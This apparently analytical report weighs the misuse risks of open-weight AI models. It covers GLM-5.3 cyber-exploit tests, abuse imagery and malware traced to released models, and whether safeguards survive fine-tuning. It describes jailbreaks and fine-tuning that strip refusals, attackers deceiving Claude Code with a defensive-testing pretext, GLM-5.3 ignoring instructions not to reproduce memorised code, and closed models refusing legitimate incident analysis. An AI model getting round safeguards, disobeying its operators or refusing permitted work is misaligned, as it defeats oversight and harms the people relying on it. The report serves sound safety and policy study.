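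| Tester | Attempts at each flaw | GLM-5.3's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Three, with the progress combined | about 8.7 |
| CAISI | Three, with the best one counted | about 9.8 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | One | 8.34 |

Z.ai had, if anything, understated its model's abilities. The Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced of five levels on eight of the 41 flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, reached that level on one flaw, and GLM-5.2 reached it on none.

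The Japanese institute initially got the opposite result. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, below the older GLM-5.2. The testers read the logs and found that the model had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it wrote for those tasks earned no points. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model. The average rose to 8.34. The institute could not tell which of the three changes had raised the score.

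A tester who stopped after the first run would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless. Attackers can also change the settings, and they can take as long as they like to find ones that work.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in the spring, was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. Z.ai's own table shows GLM-5.3 well behind Fable 5, but this is consistent with Anthropic's results because Fable 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview.

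Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic sells a competing product and wants mandatory testing, so it had reasons to publicise a dangerous Chinese model. Its finding about the model's capability is still credible, because CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and the Japanese institute, whose government has no leading AI company to protect, measured high scores too. Anthropic's claim that its own safeguards held is the one that most needs an outside check. Governments can also have an interest in the results. US officials, for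 example, regard Chinese AI companies as strategic competitors.

### Longer attacks and memorised answers

In October the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose its own route and recover from failed approaches. It completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of the tasks, although the testers used the official version of the weights.

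OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) points out that the scenarios were not identical. The two results therefore cannot give an exact gap, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 was further behind on long attacks than on single exploits. AISI had seen the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which matched one Claude model on short cyber tasks but only an older one on simulated networks. Estimates of GLM-5.3's overall lag also vary with the tests used. CAISI put it at around four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven.

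Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that the testers had deliberately added to publicly available programs. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which could reveal the flaw when compared with the altered version. In some runs this gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. Irregular had also seen closed models reconstruct code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code from memory even when Irregular explicitly told it not to.

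Because of memorisation, scores on familiar software may overstate how well a model would do on a company's private code, which was not in its training data. ExploitBench has a similar weakness because the software flaws it uses are already public, so the models' training data may have included analyses, fixes or even finished exploits.

Some evidence suggests that open models can also handle less familiar material. The blog post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test made from flaws that its author's team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM 5.1, an earlier open model, outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on it. This is a single test that outsiders cannot inspect. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating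 system that runs much of the internet. Finding those flaws does not show that the models could have turned them into working attacks.

### The same base model, two months later

Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pretraining on a large collection of text produces a base model, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and carry out long tasks. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvements over GLM-5.2 to post-training.

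Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, rated its cyber capabilities similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, which came out in February. By 14 August, further training had more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score and raised the number of ExploitGym tasks it solved in two hours from 29 to 105. Flaw finding improved much less, from 77.2 to 84.5 percent.

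CAISI's description of GLM-5.2 was accurate for the version Z.ai released. But anyone who downloaded the weights in June could in principle have trained them further to reach a level similar to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai later built on the same base model. If a regulator had allowed developers to publish any model that scored below 40 percent on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have passed with 24 percent. Two months of further work took the same base model to 54 percent, and by then nobody could have recalled the June weights.

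Supporters of open weights can reply that Z.ai itself trained and openly published the more dangerous version, so a rule requiring a test before every release would have caught it. The rule would still miss versions that someone else makes and never submits for testing.

How serious this is depends on who could repeat Z.ai's work. Z.ai had skilled staff, plenty of computing power and suitable training tasks, which few criminals have. States and other AI companies could afford the extra training if it cost tens of millions of dollars, and many criminal groups could afford it too if it cost $50,000. A reliable estimate of that cost would be among the most useful numbers in the dispute. As with removing safeguards, though, one group could do the work and publish the result for others to use.

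GLM-5.3 makes OpenAI's 2025 worst-case study less reassuring. In that study, training gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises hardly improved its scores. Z.ai's training was much broader and also improved performance on complex coding and long tasks, which are useful for building exploits. A test before release that adds only a small amount of hacking practice may therefore miss most of the potential gain. Testers could allow for this by setting the pass mark well below the level they consider dangerous, but this would hold back some models that would never have become dangerous.

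### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

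Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises Moonshot for explaining frankly how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures before the weights were released.

Maier infers that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in post-training. If so, K3.1 Pro retains whatever the base model learned about hacking, and Moonshot has mostly avoided adding to it. Z.ai's experience suggests that someone else could add cyber training later. A low score for K3.1 Pro as published could therefore understate what the model can do after more training. It would be more informative to train the model on cyber tasks and measure how much computing power it needs to match GLM-5.3.

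### From test scores to real attacks

ExploitBench tests V8 alone, but a real browser encloses V8 in further protections. An attacker with a complete exploit from the test would still have to defeat those protections to control someone's computer. The simulated networks leave out the people and software that watch for intruders. More realistic tests would have the model attack a defended browser or network while a security team looks for it. Testers could then measure how often the model reaches its goal before anyone notices.

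Tests would also have to include people, because none of these tests measures uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do. A trial could have security students or professional testers attack the same practice network with and without GLM-5.3, and record how many succeed and how long they take. The model may save experts time and give beginners new abilities, and a score for the model alone cannot distinguish these effects.

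The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost $679, or about $17 per flaw. The model reached the highest level on eight flaws, so the total comes to about $85 for each of those. If a skilled person needs days to do the same job, such prices could let criminals attack targets that were previously not worth the effort. But the estimate covers known flaws in one program under test conditions, and excludes the cost of finding victims and getting money out of them.

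Other obstacles may limit cybercrime more than the difficulty of developing exploits does. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back. They depend on an underground economy of people who sell access, move payments and trade tools. Saxe expects the larger change to come from privately run AI agents that help with many of these tasks at once, with a human supervising some of the time. If he is right, a model with a mediocre exploit score could still increase crime considerably, and a much better score might increase it less than one would expect from the tests.

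Records of actual attacks could show whether the scores predict real attacks. Security teams already keep lists of flaws that attackers have used. Researchers could use these lists to check whether, among flaws of similar severity, attackers more often use the ones that an open model can exploit in tests, and whether the difference grows after the model's release. The Japanese institute has proposed adding model test results to the information companies use to decide which flaws to fix first, but it has not yet tested whether this improves their decisions.

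## Harm already traced to released models

Showing that open weights have contributed to harm requires evidence from actual cases, not just test scores. An investigator has to establish that the harm occurred, that an open-weight model helped cause it, and that the culprit could not easily have used a closed model or older software instead. The evidence comes closest to meeting all three conditions for sexual images of children. For sexual images of adults, it clearly meets the first two, but closed services have also produced huge numbers of these images. In hacking and fraud, investigators have occasionally identified an open model but have seldom shown that its open weights mattered, and the best-documented cases involve closed models.

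### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse in 2025. It found 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. AI-generated material is still a fairly small share of what the charity handles.

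The charity found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025, not counting videos, according to Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. In the same six months, British children made 420 reports of nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary image editing, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

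These counts all cover both open and closed tools, and better searching could explain part of the rise. The evidence for a link to open weights comes from observing offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems their "tool of choice" because they run on the offender's own machine without moderation. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. Offenders can therefore use old abuse images to make unlimited new ones.

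The analysts also saw forum members advise one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok, because the company might keep records and trace its users. Some forums ban anyone who tries these services. This is the best evidence that open weights add to the harm, since these offenders are avoiding the closed alternative. It does not show how many would have given up without open models and how many would have risked using a cloud service or gone back to older editing software.

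*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also identifies modified open image models as the most common tools for making such material. It relies partly on the same charity's earlier work, so the two sources are not fully independent.

### Sexual images of adults

Researchers have measured the trade in sexual images of adults more directly. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that produce images of identifiable people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants labelled by hand, 96 percent depicted women.

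Most of the variants are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files that change what a model produces without altering its original weights. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs of the person and a good home computer. LoRAs are also easy to pass on, and whoever receives one can make any number of pictures with it. Civitai, the site that hosted most of the variants, lets users offer a reward for work they want done. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of these offers ask for a LoRA.

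Download counts are an imperfect measure of harm because they don't measure how people used the files. Only 14.5 percent of the variants were tagged "sexy", and well under 1 percent were tagged "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that makers disguise the variants' purpose because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people.

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) spent 41 days in early 2026 collecting posts from a board on the website 4chan where users ask strangers to make sexual images of someone, often from an ordinary photograph. They identified 24,105 such images and videos, 56 percent of which targeted people who were not celebrities. In earlier studies, 4.7 percent of targets were not celebrities, but part of the difference comes from the choice of website, since one much-studied site allowed only celebrities as targets.

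A commercial detector attributed 42.4 percent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family of open models and 15.3 percent to Flux, another family with open weights. It attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, an open video model from China. These attributions are the detector's best guesses, and they don't show whether the person who made an image or video ran the model at home or through a website. Still, the detector would have to be greatly over-counting open models, especially in video, for them not to be in the lead.

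Modification mattered for two reasons. First, Stable Diffusion can produce sexual images but is worse at depicting a particular person without extra training, which LoRAs supply. Second, Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate content out of the training data, but users can fine-tune the model to restore its ability to generate such content. A custom model of the victim is becoming less necessary, however, because many makers of these images now need only one photograph. This helps explain why so many victims are private individuals.

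Cui and colleagues also found links to 1,451 models whose makers described them as sexual. Almost all were on one archive that preserves models removed from other sites. Of the models on that archive, 63 percent had disappeared from their original site at least once, but people could still download them.

Few of the people asking for images could make them. A small group of skilled users supplied images to most of those who couldn't, so the harm spread without widespread technical skill. The most prolific of these users made 780 items.

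These cases involve image and video models, many of which run on a home computer. They show that people modify released models for abuse and that deletion fails, but they are little evidence of how many criminals would run a text model as large as Kimi K3.

### The reply that closed services do it too

Supporters of open weights can point to Grok as a case of harm from a model that its developer, xAI, runs on its own servers. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had Grok edit photographs of women to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

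The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from an 11-day period and estimated that Grok had generated 3 million sexualised images in that time, about 23,000 of them of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. This total is not directly comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's counts of criminal material, because "sexualised" is a broader category that includes people in bikinis. But Grok probably produced more such images in two weeks than Cui and colleagues would have found on their board in years.

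Closed access evidently protects nobody if the host does not use its controls, but it does give a government or an angry public a company to pressure. X restricted the feature on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. No company could have imposed even that partial restriction on copies of Stable Diffusion.

Locally run open models are only one way to make such images. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) also lists commercial websites and ordinary photo editors. Some websites charge as little as six cents an image. A website may run a modified open model, in which case open weights contributed to the harm even though the website's customers never downloaded the model. For this reason, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) treats datasets, models and the interfaces built on them as one supply chain.

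Open models have certainly been used on a large scale to make such images of adults, but many of these images would exist without them. The added harm is clearer for images of children, because offenders have a strong reason to avoid a company that could report them.

### Open text models in hacking and fraud

The evidence about text models is much thinner. One of the firmest cases dates from July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that hackers had sent to government officials. On an infected computer, the program prompted an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder, to write commands for collecting files and system information. CERT-UA linked LameHug with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence.

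The hackers behind LameHug used an open model in a real operation, but they may not have needed one. LameHug contacted the model through Hugging Face's online service, so a company could have seen and blocked the requests. The commands were also simple enough that a programmer could have written them in advance.

A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. ESET had identified the model correctly, but PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, with no criminals or victims involved.

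Other evidence concerns preparation for misuse. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found variants trained specifically for malicious tasks. Many people disable safeguards for harmless reasons, so the number of models altered this way is a poor estimate of criminal interest.

About a week after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that a basic excuse, such as wanting to protect one's own company, was sometimes enough. A ransomware analyst told Axios that criminals who now buy chatbots made for crime, or stolen access to closed models, could build their own chatbots with GLM-5.2 and use them to write phishing emails and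 fraud scripts.

The prediction is plausible, but Axios describes no confirmed attack. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who had seen the forum posts, also said that much of the AI-written malware in real use was not very good, and that criminals did not yet have the skill to do what they wanted. He said this before GLM-5.3 was released, which is far better at building exploits.

The warnings about GLM-5.3, including the one from Fasano and colleagues, are based mainly on tests. The test results give good reason to expect misuse, but they don't show that any has occurred.

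### What closed developers have caught

Anthropic published a far more detailed case in November 2025. It said a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

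Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few decisions at important points. The model made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work. Anthropic left out the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account, so readers largely have to trust Anthropic on the details.

Three months earlier the company had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. It had also described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face also began with closed models, in this case OpenAI's own agents. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the breach.

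These cases weaken the claim that keeping weights private prevents serious misuse. Safeguards did not stop the espionage group from starting, and several organisations had lost data before Anthropic closed the accounts. But monitoring allowed the company to end the campaign, warn the victims and learn how the attackers worked.

Chinese state hackers could have run a Chinese open model in private, but they used Claude, an American service whose developer could monitor them. They probably did so because Claude was enough better to justify the risk of exposure. If so, attackers will have less reason to take that risk as open models improve, and the most capable groups may be the first that developers can no longer monitor.

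### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

The developer of a closed model can search its users' requests, payment details and network addresses for suspicious patterns, and look back through an attacker's history once it identifies them. Nobody has such records for a model running on a criminal's own computer. An investigator may find the attacker's program after a break-in, but a stolen password or a working exploit does not show which model, if any, helped the attacker obtain it.

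We would therefore expect more public reports about Claude than about GLM even if criminals used both equally. The number of reports also depends on how hard a company looks for misuse and how much it publishes, so a developer that investigates thoroughly will seem to have a more dangerous product than one that does not investigate.

Harmful images are easier to trace to a model than hacking is, because the image itself is evidence. A detector can estimate which model made it, and the file sometimes names the model and LoRA, unless someone has removed that information. This partly explains why the evidence is stronger for abuse imagery. Hackers could be using open models heavily while leaving far less evidence.

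How much the silence proves depends on the chance that investigators would trace an attack to an open model and say so publicly. The table gives the probability of seeing no public case in a year, with invented numbers and assuming that each attack has an independent chance of exposure:

| Attacks using open models | Investigators expose 1 in 100 | Investigators expose 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82 percent | 36 percent |
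| 200 | 13 percent | less than 0.01 percent |

If they expose only one attack in 100, a year without reports is about as likely with 20 attacks as with none, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. With 200 attacks, such a year would be surprising. A lack of reports is therefore some evidence against very widespread use in serious attacks, but almost none against occasional use by careful groups. It is even weaker evidence in the first months after a release, because investigations take time. Anthropic needed about two months to publish the espionage case, even though it had all the records.

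A successful biological attack or a wave of crippling intrusions would be obvious even if no one identified the model used. The absence of such events is good evidence that open models have not yet caused a catastrophe, but because such disasters are rare, it is weak evidence about the risk next year.

Better data would not require anyone to monitor private computers:

- Companies that host open models, such as Hugging Face and the cloud providers, could publish the misuse they detect, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. LameHug shows that some attackers use these services.
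- Police and security firms could record which models they find on seized machines, in malware and in its network traffic. If they also recorded the cases where they looked and found none, researchers could estimate the share of attacks that involve an open model.
- Child-protection bodies could report how often the images they assess contain traces of a particular model, and how often nobody can tell.
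- Researchers could follow the same criminal forums before and after each major release, and count completed sales and attacks separately from boasts.
- Closed developers could say how many accounts they examined and how many they banned, so that readers could distinguish more misuse from more searching.

*Open Technical Problems* lists tracing models and their modified versions among the field's unsolved problems. Tracing methods would help most with images and openly shared models. A hacker who keeps a modified model private and uses it only to write code would remain hard to detect, so estimates of that risk will still depend heavily on tests and on the few machines that investigators recover.

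## Whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

People who have a model's weights can keep training it for as long as they like. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard built into the weights. Developers can only try to make removing safeguards too expensive or laborious to be worthwhile.

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights once. Steps measure effort only crudely because batches vary in size, but the main kinds of safeguard differ so much in durability that step counts still distinguish them.

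### Refusal training

Fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with refusals changes how it responds to dangerous questions, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around the model's underlying abilities.

People with the weights can easily undo refusal training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, safety fine-tuning and similar methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of training meant to defeat them. OpenAI removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals when it tested the model for misuse. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also unintentionally weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests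 without noticing.

Refusals hide more dangerous ability in larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights on biochemical and cyber tasks. They compared the safeguarded models with modified versions and found that the difference in dangerous ability grew with size. A small model and a large one could therefore look equally safe when tested as released, even though the large one would be much more dangerous once modified.

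Refusals still stop people who use the official version and don't know how to change it. But they also sometimes block legitimate work, as they did when Hugging Face asked the closed models to analyse an attack on its own systems.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge itself from a trained model. The developer prepares one collection of texts on the dangerous subject and another on subjects the model should still know. Further training then adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on the first collection but as well as before on the second.

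Circuit breaking is one of the strongest methods. Each layer of a model calculates a long list of numbers from the text and passes it to the next layer. Circuit breaking trains the model to produce very different lists than before for dangerous texts, while keeping the lists for harmless texts the same. The later layers then receive scrambled information about the dangerous subject, so the model cannot give a useful answer.

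O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking on a model with 6.9 billion weights. The method suppressed knowledge related to biological threats well and had only minor effects on other abilities. But when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, the safeguard quickly stopped working. That text could not have taught the model about biological threats, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in the weights.

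### Training against simulated attacks

Researchers then tried to make such safeguards last by simulating tampering during training. The program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it on harmful examples as an attacker would, and measures how much of the dangerous ability returns. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less, while training it to keep its ordinary skills. The program repeats this many times with different simulated attacks.

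The inventors of these defences often reported that a model could withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Other teams then attacked the same kinds of defence and found them much less durable. *Open Technical Problems* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* both report that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most.

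Part of the difference may come from the units, because 10,000 examples make only 625 steps with 16 per batch. A more basic problem is that the developer can simulate only some of the possible attacks, and a defence that holds against those may fail against others. Even a change in the attacker's training settings can affect whether it holds.

The defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method, TAR, because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. This history is a good reason to doubt new claims of durability until someone other than the inventors has attacked the method.

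### Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data

The most durable safeguard so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published the most detailed test of this approach. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in which texts were left out.

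The filter had two stages:

1. **A list of suspicious terms.** A language model drew up the list from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A program then searched every training document and cleared those with fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92 percent of them.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the remaining texts and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the document was removed.

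The filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. For the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that the list had flagged. This removed 8.4 percent of the main training texts and 9.4 percent of those used in a shorter final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase lowered the 9.4 percent to 5 percent, because it classified many of the flagged texts as harmless.

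They then measured what the models knew, using questions about weapons-related biology that are fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right on the standard version of this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test.

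The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on texts related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking.

| What the testers did | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked questions without changing the model | The model knew little | The model knew little |
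| Fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text | No change | The safeguard soon stopped working |
| Fine-tuned the model on texts about biological threats | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Less than a tenth as much resistance |
| Gave the model a passage containing the answer | The model answered well | The model resisted answering |
| Fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage | The safeguard failed | The safeguard failed |

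The difference probably arises because a model without the knowledge has to learn it, while a model with suppressed knowledge only has to regain access to it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filter caused no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to biology. It most hurts biologists with legitimate uses for the missing knowledge, such as a vaccine researcher who wants to ask about viruses. The filter removed so much text that it may also have had side effects that standard tests do not measure.

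O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about the subject. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related documents with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

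### How much 10,000 steps is worth

The attack used about 300 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the number used in the model's original training. It took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost.

They think the main obstacle may be finding suitable texts. The collection they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. Dangerous material could be harder to collect than their harmless substitute, but nobody knows how good the texts have to be.

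The models were also small and weak by current standards; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. O'Brien and colleagues worked only with text, did not train the models to hold conversations, and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Another attack might have worked better than the ones they tried. Their result is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than the alternatives, but we cannot tell from it how long filtering would last in a frontier model.

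### When the user supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to help write 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. When the model could read the relevant summary, filtering made little difference. Many AI systems can search the web, so they can find such texts on their own.

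Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped it resist answering even when testers gave it the passage. However, no combination of safeguards worked when the testers also fine-tuned the model.

How serious this is depends on what the attacker lacks. If someone already has the right paper, or can find it with a search engine, a model that only repeats its contents adds little. That fits the biology trial in which the organisers gave everyone the key paper and the models provided no advantage. A model with background knowledge could do more, such as noticing that two papers contradict each other or working out why a procedure failed. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers on the web, and models with background knowledge may likewise be better at it than models without. *Open Technical Problems* notes that nobody had tested this in large models. If it is true, filtering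 would still reduce the help a model gives to someone who can search.

### Whether filtering works at larger scales

It is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. They learn more from each example, so a few dangerous documents that the filter misses could matter more. Models can also infer facts that no single training document states, and a filter that examines one document at a time would not catch those facts.

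*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) extends the approach to models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict what a protein does or to design new ones. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but no worse at predicting other proteins.

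Filtering did not become less effective as the models grew, which is encouraging. But the largest of these models is smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and protein databases are unusually easy to filter because they usually record which organism each protein comes from. An article about vaccines, by contrast, may contain a dangerous paragraph without any label.

The protein study also describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard to date. It cites *Deep Ignorance* and a 2026 paper by Rathi and Radford for the finding that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing safeguards added after training.

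Filtering does not always work, though. *Open Technical Problems* reports that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that filters aimed at narrow scientific topics have done worse than those covering a whole field. The reasons are hard to work out because developers rarely disclose what they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

### Keeping dangerous skills in a separate part of the model

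Filtering forces a developer to choose between a model with knowledge of a dangerous subject and one without it. Modular training is meant to produce both in the same training run. The developer labels the texts on that subject and reserves part of the network for them. During training, labelled texts change only the reserved weights, and other texts train the rest of the network. The developer deletes the reserved part before publishing the model, but can keep the complete version on its own servers for trusted customers.

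At best, the published part would resemble a model trained on filtered data, and restoring the missing knowledge would probably take about as much training as it would for that model. The separation could also be incomplete, because the shared part of the network may learn from dangerous texts that the labels miss. The two parts may also come to depend on each other, so that deleting one damages the other. A fair test would therefore compare the published part with a filtered model of the same size on both durability and ordinary skills. Modular training also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information.

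A closed developer can get a similar result with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. The published weights would contain none of that knowledge, and the developer would not need to train a second model.

Developers could also withhold an ordinary part of the network, so that users run most of the model themselves and connect to the developer's server for the rest. *Open Technical Problems* treats this as a possible stage before full release, since users can't run the model independently. Attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts of small models, but researchers understand little about how hard this would be for a frontier model. Constant communication with the server also slows the model down. Developers could instead encrypt the weights without withholding any, but current methods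 can handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering seems to work best when an ability depends on precise facts that appear in only a small share of the training texts. Much of the knowledge needed to work with a dangerous virus is like this. A model can be good at law, poetry and programming without being trained on that knowledge.

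Filtering is less effective against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project, which had removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. These models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, so it can still do both when examples are left out of its training data.

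Hacking requires some specialised facts, but it also depends on skills that any good programmer needs. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how it could make the program misbehave, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. Even if a developer removed every article on hacking from the training data, the model could still learn about software flaws from ordinary discussions of how to fix them. Removing those discussions would make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main uses companies pay for.

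Hacking skills may also be easier to restore. A computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked, so a model can improve through trial and error. In biology, the equivalent check often requires a laboratory. The need for expert-written texts may protect a filtered biology model, but trial and error would make that need a weaker obstacle in hacking.

The further training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 supports this concern, since it improved general coding and exploit building together. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so it would be a good model for testing how long the effects of such filtering last.

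*Open Technical Problems* lists this overlap between useful and dangerous skills as an open question for data filtering. Until someone answers that question, filtering's success in biology is weak evidence that it would make a capable programming model safe to publish.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

The overlap also makes it hard to decide what a model should refuse. In 2026 tests by the safety non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The Next Web reported these results in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing a TechCrunch report. According to the article, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on such tasks.

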